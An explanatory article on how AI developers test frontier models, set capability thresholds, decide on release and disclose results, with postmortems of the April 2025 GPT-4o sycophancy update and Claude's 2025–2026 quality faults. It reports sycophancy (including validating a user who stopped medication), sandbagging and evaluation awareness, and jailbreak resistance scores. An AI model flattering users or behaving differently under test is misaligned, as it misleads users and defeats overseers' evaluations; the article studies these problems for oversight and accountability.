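# How AI companies test models and decide whether to release them, and what they tell the public

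## How an AI model gets from training to release, and who decides

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model before offering it to the public. They check how well it performs, whether it could help someone cause serious harm, and whether it behaves as they intend. Someone at the company then decides whether to release the model, release it with limits, delay it or cancel it. With most major releases, the developer publishes a report called a system card or model card, which describes the model's tests, its risks and the protections around it. Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to disclose some information, but the release decision still rests mostly with the company.

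Release decisions became a public issue in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it, and declined to publish the full version. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations. It first released a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then larger ones in May and August. In November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Some researchers thought OpenAI had been too cautious, and GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards, but companies still release models in stages and explain publicly why they do so.

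Companies now usually explain their release decisions by referring to a safety framework, a set of written rules that link dangerous abilities to required protections. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish such rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve that had done so and six that had not.

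### From candidate model to public product

Training produces a series of saved versions, and the developer picks one as the candidate for release. Whether the candidate goes through the full safety process depends on how new it is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model (one near the limit of what AI can currently do) that the company plans to release, and any other new or changed deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a new level of danger. It ordinarily doesn't cover small updates unless the model's abilities have jumped unexpectedly. The framework also addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Other tests have to find less serious faults.

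Testing usually starts with offline evaluations, in which the developer runs the model on a fixed set of tasks before any user sees it. For its automated tests of dangerous abilities, OpenAI sets a warning score in advance. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use its strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses. The questions on biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. OpenAI still regards a one-off result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to draw them out. Developers also run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model does what people intend, stays within its permissions and reports honestly.

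When automated scores leave doubt, the company can turn to human experts. OpenAI's framework allows for specialist consultations and laboratory studies, which cost far more than a question set and resemble the real danger more closely. Experts also take part in red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model do harm or break its rules. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024.

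The developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger protections. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice meaningful help to make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI considers how sound the tests were as well as the scores. In May 2026 the company published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets the new disclosure laws. The document says OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule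 that out.

Crossing a threshold triggers work on safeguards, the protections a developer adds around or inside a model. A model at the High threshold needs them before release, and one at the Critical threshold needs them while it is still in development. OpenAI plans for harm from malicious users and from misaligned models that do damage of their own accord. For each plausible route to severe harm, the team names a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and the level it must reach. Safeguards against malicious users might include training the model to refuse, running software that detects and blocks misuse, or limiting access to trusted customers. Safeguards against a misaligned model might include requiring human approval for risky actions or running the model on a sealed-off computer without internet access.

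OpenAI says its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it attaches no number to the phrase. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, objected that the passages on safeguards mostly leave out any level of assurance, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. That seems right judging by the text alone, since two honest readers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its word. The 2026 governance framework helps a little by requiring the company to write down why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning.

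A company's own staff often start using a model before its release, which the industry calls internal deployment. This can carry its own risks, since a capable model working on company systems could do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research the company confines models to sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and during internal deployment it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for an earlier checkpoint, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may continue. OpenAI presented this as a goal with early guidelines and was still working on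 a framework to codify the practice.

Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer, may also test the model or review the developer's case that it is safe. Governments have their own testers, including CAISI, a centre within the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI arranges outside tests if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. It has since started more regular outside assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work on site in a secure environment, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

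A limited release gives the model to selected users or partners, and a general release opens it to everyone. The limited release lets the developer watch real use while few people can misuse the model. When updating a product that already has many users, developers also run A/B tests. They give some users the new version and others the old one, then compare reactions to see which version users like more, though it may not be the one that is better for them.

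After release, developers monitor their models. The methods OpenAI lists are automated detection, human review, investigations and intelligence about hostile groups. For harmful manipulation, such as covert political influence campaigns, it expects to rely more on monitoring than on tests before release. If something goes wrong, the developer can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update in April 2025. Withdrawal works only while the model runs on the company's own computers, because a developer cannot recall copies of a model once it has published the parameters for anyone to download.

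### What a clean test proves

Release decisions depend heavily on test results, but a model with a perfect score can still have a failure rate above zero. Suppose a developer runs a model 300 times and it never fails. If the model's unknown true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is about 4.9% for a failure rate of 1%, and smaller for higher rates, so statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

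The same reasoning works for any number of runs, *n*. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

With a bound of 1%, the model could still fail up to 10,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that. A model that fails about 1,000 times in a million uses would pass the same 300 runs without a failure about 74% of the time. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need three million runs without a failure.

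Even that calculation assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real use. If 2% of real requests are of a kind the test leaves out, and the model fails on half of those, it fails on 1% of all requests even if it handles everything in the test perfectly. Three million clean runs would not reveal the problem. Repetition also weakens the result, because 300 runs made up of thirty rewordings each of ten questions may give little more information than ten runs.

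The bound also fails if the model behaves differently when someone is testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is in a test. If the model then takes more care, its clean runs will reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI lists a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model's test performance differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. OpenAI plans to find a test method that overcomes the sandbagging or else assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. More runs of the same test would not help, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to make the model's alignment break down.

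### Who recommends, who decides and who oversees

At OpenAI, a panel of company leaders from several departments, called the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations about release. It receives a Capabilities Report with the test results and can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. A Safeguards Report then describes the protections and the remaining risk. The group can recommend release, request more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

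At OpenAI, the "go/no-go" decision belongs to "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership accepts or rejects the advisory group's advice and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members and chair to one-year terms, and can decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". On paper, only the board of directors can reverse Leadership's decision on a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

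The current version of the framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing Critical threshold to a new model on 1 September. Both oversight bodies were still in place that autumn, when three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to them. It is less clear who now prepares the evidence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had spread the Preparedness team's work across other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for each danger report to its head of safety.

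Christiano joined the board committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Such a statement is unusual from a new member of an oversight committee, and it suggests that the committee's existence should not by itself reassure anyone.

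Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, received reports on capabilities and safeguards and made the final decision. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, also received the reports. The board approved changes to the policy, and the company consulted the Trust on them. Stelling and colleagues found no other company that described a comparable officer in such detail, but they could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. A person who does both is in effect checking their own work. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, and published lengthy reasons for the change.

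Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three bodies that might review a decision: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The company released a third version in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described it as covering more risks and refining how it assesses them. Stelling and colleagues noticed that this version also replaced the three names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may still meet as before, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework alone which body reviews a release.

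### What OpenAI promises to publish

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the capability results for each risk category it tracks, its reasoning for the deployment decision, and any other decisive context. If the model is above the High threshold, the company also describes the safeguards. It may shorten or redact any of this where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety.

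The list leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Employees may ask for a summary of it, within limits, but the public has no right to one. A system card can therefore include OpenAI's reasons for releasing a model but omit whether its own advisers supported the release. The promise concerns deployments, so it also does not clearly extend to a model that the company delays or cancels.

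### How firm the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made the fullest comparison of these documents. They first posted it in December 2025 and have since added notes on later changes. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve companies' frameworks on each, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed all 780 scores. The researchers counted only what the frameworks contain, and scored "we will" higher than "we may consider".

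Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. Low scores are to be expected when a young industry is held to the standards of nuclear power. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose systems of this kind. But the industry's immaturity can't be the whole explanation, because a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

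Much of the shortfall comes from wording. Most of the frameworks attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps, including pausing development. In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote that it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it had changed the text to "we may notify". Such flexibility is defensible because nobody yet knows which measures will work, and a rigid promise can force a company to do something useless. But it also means that outsiders cannot predict what the company will do or establish afterwards whether it broke its word.

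The study also concludes that it is unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. Its summary does not give the number of companies where this is so, and the detailed scores are mixed. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on procedures for go/no-go decisions, and six of those scored 75%, with clear criteria that include who decides. But nine scored 10% or less on board-level oversight of risk, and seven scored that low on internal functions that can challenge management. Companies therefore seem to be clearer about who approves a release, typically the executive leadership, than about whether anyone can stop one. All twelve scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression.

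These scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. A company also gets credit for making a commitment, whether or not the commitment is any good, so it could earn points for a capability threshold set far too high. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

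## Faults that passed testing: ChatGPT in April 2025 and Claude in August 2025

Most faults that users notice, such as a chatbot that flatters them or a coding assistant that forgets what it was doing, are far smaller than the harms that safety frameworks cover. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for such faults missed serious ones. Each company then published a postmortem explaining what had failed and why.

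### The GPT-4o update, day by day

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its full postmortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality.

Users complained right away that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that when a user claimed to have stopped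 taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. It includes flattery, but OpenAI also counted validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company monitored the update over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The change was quick because it needed no retraining, but a system prompt affects a model's answers less than training does. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

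In a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed OpenAI's longer postmortem and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

### How user approval can teach flattery

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI trains an existing model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The updated model's behavior depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

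A modest change in the weights can teach a model to flatter rather than be frank, even though nobody has told it to. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* overall and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4*w*. Training therefore rewards the frank answer more when *w* is below 0.375 and the flattering answer more when *w* is above it.

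The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

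Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, offered a more specific explanation in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Lambert inferred that OpenAI had built a reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When training combines several rewards, Lambert argued, the model improves fastest on whichever is easiest to satisfy, and this one was probably too easy. This broadly matches the Times investigation, which found that OpenAI's own teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI called its own account an early assessment and its postmortem includes no experiment in which the company retrained the model without the thumbs signal.

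### What the four kinds of check found

OpenAI described four kinds of check before an update, including offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results of these evaluations generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but hadn't yet made that research part of the release process.

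OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm by malicious users and checked answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A model could pass most of these tests and still flatter an ordinary user who asked for an opinion on a business plan. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

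In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report details that OpenAI left out. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores on users. Staff came to call the winning version HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

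The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then judged the result partly by the same kind of clicks. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a test. The good result therefore added little independent evidence that the update was good for people, however many users took part.

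The remaining check was the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists, who talk to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off.

### The decision to launch

The model had scored well and test users liked it, but OpenAI had also received a complaint about a problem that nobody had measured. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

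The decision can be defended given what was known at the time. Lambert estimated that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, nearly all of which looked strong, and pointed out that AI researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. Nobody knows how often testers' impressions are wrong. New models often seem odd in some way, and a company that held back a model every time a specialist felt uneasy would release very little.

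But OpenAI could have followed up on the complaint by measuring sycophancy. Its Model Spec already included a rule against it, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Writing prompts that invite flattery and comparing the old and new versions' responses would have taken a few days, a small effort for a product that 500 million people used each week.

It is also unclear how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to continue the conversation and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding. But a warning that names the fault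 is much harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is off, and OpenAI described only the feeling in its postmortem.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI's most important promise in the postmortem was to treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

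The sycophancy test appeared within months, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline sycophancy evaluation, where lower is better, and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI also disclosed that it had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. That is a sensible way to reduce the behaviour, but it makes a similar score weaker evidence of success, because the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer recognises. The A/B results are somewhat stronger evidence because they came from real conversations.

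In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI added new sets of difficult test conversations. By November, its standard safety review before release included tests of emotional reliance and of replies to users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The addendum has no separate sycophancy score, and neither do two later cards, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) from March and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) from May. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but readers of these cards can't compare scores from one model to the next.

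Evidence on whether behaviour can block a launch is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, both offline and in early A/B tests. The company noted that the A/B result was statistically weak and that the model still did better than the August version. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on offline self-harm tests. So did GPT-5.6 Sol, in an update described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and its decline was statistically significant. OpenAI released both models after trials with real users showed no increase in bad replies about self-harm.

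In these decisions, as in April 2025, OpenAI let a reassuring trial with users outweigh a worrying result. This time the trials counted harmful replies, which is much better than counting satisfied users. But harmful replies are rare, so small A/B tests give very uncertain estimates, as OpenAI itself warned. Suppose one in 10,000 of the old version's replies is harmful and each version gives 50,000 replies. The old version would produce about five harmful replies. If the new version's rate were 50% higher, it would produce seven or eight, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI deliberately makes its offline conversations harder than ordinary use, so harmful replies are more common in them than users would find. In practice, "blocking" seems to mean that OpenAI weighs a decline before launch and may still accept it. A model's behaviour can still stop a release, as it did when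 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI did keep its promise to say more about updates and their limitations. It published the declines in all these cases. It also gave the August 2026 update its own system card, whereas in April 2025 it hadn't planned to draw attention to the change.

Reward signals continued to cause unexpected behaviour after testing improved. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. In 76.2% of the training datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward favoured answers with those words. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI learned of the problem from users and employees, not from an evaluation. It retired the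 personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The habit was harmless, but it seems to have arisen in much the same way as the flattery.

Outside researchers still found plenty of sycophancy in September 2026. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in 390 scenarios, each a conversation of several turns. Under an ordinary system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. In 94% of the failures, the fault came after the model's first reply, so a test that grades only that reply would miss nearly all of them. Telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first reduced its failures to 3.1%. But the same instruction raised its failures from 0.9% to 15.5% in 110 other scenarios, which tested whether a model would still support a user when support was right. A company that tracked only sycophancy could therefore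 improve its score by making its model withhold support that users should get.

### Claude's bad answers in August 2025

Claude's faults in August 2025 came from the systems that run the models rather than from training, so even a perfect evaluation of the models before release would not have found them. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to give every user answers of the same quality whichever chips are used. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, describes how separate bugs interfered with this.

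From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4's requests. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread work between servers, which made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4's requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

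The percentages differ so much partly because people send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.992^45) of encountering the error at least once. The messages weren't actually independent, because once one had reached a wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. As a result, some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

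On 25 August a faulty setting on servers with Google chips began to corrupt some of Claude's answers. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some replies to English questions, and some code contained obvious errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

Another bug was harder to find. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of one, and uses those probabilities to choose. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its system on Google chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and produced different results for which token ranked highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, but removing it exposed a flaw in a shortcut for finding likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results,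 and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups of users first. The benchmarks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance.

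Noise could hide the routing error. On a test of 1,000 questions that Claude normally answers with 80% accuracy, chance alone would typically move the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If the error affected 0.8% of the questions and made all of those answers wrong, the score would fall by less than one point. A test run on a correctly configured server wouldn't reveal the error at all.

User reports contained better evidence, but Anthropic struggled to interpret them. The complaints that began in early August looked like the ones Anthropic usually received, and each bug caused different symptoms on different systems. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine server change.

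Anthropic built evaluations that were better at telling a working system from a broken one. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, accepting a small loss of efficiency. These measures address the causes Anthropic had identified, but they apply mainly to the systems that run the model, and the next faults appeared in the product built around the model.

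### Claude Code declines again in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced a month of complaints to three changes in its products. The changes did not affect the service that developers use to reach Claude directly.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

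On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without its reasons for earlier choices. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by its staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

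On 16 April Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. When it later removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The reasoning bug supports the complaint that Anthropic's tests weren't close enough to what customers used. The company said more employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt. It also said it would gradually roll out changes that might reduce intelligence. Lowering the reasoning setting was a different kind of mistake, because the tests had found the loss of quality but Anthropic misjudged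 how much users would mind.

### What companies tell after a failure

A system card can cover only the tests a company thought of before launch. If OpenAI had published one for the April 2025 update, it could truthfully have listed good offline scores and favourable user reactions. Only the postmortem explained that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and had released the update despite some testers' doubts. Lambert expected people to cite the postmortem as one of the best summaries of how leading companies decide on such releases. Anthropic's postmortems are similarly useful for understanding how a model in testing can differ from the product people use.

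But a company decides which questions its postmortem answers. In a Georgetown Law brief, four former US government technologists asked who had authorised the GPT-4o update, what score it had needed to pass, and how OpenAI had verified its fixes. OpenAI had published only summaries of the fixes and hadn't arranged for independent checks. It had explained why "we" launched the model but hadn't said who had the authority to stop the launch.

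OpenAI's account of the rollback was also incomplete. The company told users that they were back on a version with more balanced responses, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that this version, which dated from late March and was called GG inside the company, was itself sycophantic. Altman had publicly acknowledged that the last couple of updates were too flattering, but OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman was already receiving strange emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So the harmful behaviour began before the April update, and restoring GG couldn't have ended it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it still scored higher for sycophancy than any of the company's other models, according to Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone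 GPT-4o model*.

Anthropic's early notices also made the fault seem milder than its later figures did. On its status page in September 2025, Anthropic referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, 2025) and added that the impact had grown from 29 August. According to the public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company promised a technical postmortem on 12 September and published it five days later. Users could not learn about the 16% peak or the 30% of Claude Code users until then. The early wording was defensible as a share of all requests, but programmers could learn little from it about their own chance of meeting the fault.

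In 2026 the delay did more damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they felt "gaslit" and had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic rejected the charge that it hadn't been transparent. It had explained the lower reasoning setting inside the product when it made the change.

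Many users also suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality to save scarce computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its systems but said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that the faults had specific technical causes. The postmortem supports this for the reasoning bug, which nobody would have introduced on purpose. Lowering the reasoning setting, however, shortened waits and would also have saved computing power. Anthropic gave the waits and users' usage limits as its reasons, and neither the postmortem nor any records available to outsiders can show whether its costs also played a part.

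## Models launched without a safety report, and the laws that now require one

OpenAI published no system card for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and no law required one. Three new models also reached users without a card that spring and summer: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Google and xAI published cards weeks later, while OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 didn't need its own. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a report by the day they release a model. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Under European Union rules, most of the information goes to a regulator.

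### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on Monday 14 April 2025, at first only for developers who build it into their own programs. The company said the model beat some of its earlier ones on certain tests, particularly of programming. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI hadn't published a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

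Two days later OpenAI released a full system card with o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI reported in the card that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. This gives some support to the company's explanation, because a model less capable than o3 was probably below the threshold too. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, made a similar argument in May, saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence.

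But system cards also cover how easily users can get around a model's refusals, and a less capable model can be worse at resisting such attempts. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on 14 May and gave users who don't pay a smaller version (Abdullahi, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*). VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported GPT-4.1's results on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals. The model scored 0.23 on an academic test called StrongReject, behind both o3 and GPT-4o-mini, and 0.96 on jailbreaks collected from people. VentureBeat took the higher score as a sign of better safety in typical use. That may be right, but a business offering GPT-4.1 to the public would have wanted both scores. Developers had already been using the model for a month by the time it reached ChatGPT.

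OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI had apparently never given the model its own system card.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" release

When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it called the model its most capable yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It also labelled the model experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said in an interview recounted in All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports* that experimental releases let Google gather feedback and improve a model before its full launch. Doshi said that Google had already done safety tests and red teaming, and that it would publish the model card once the model was generally available.

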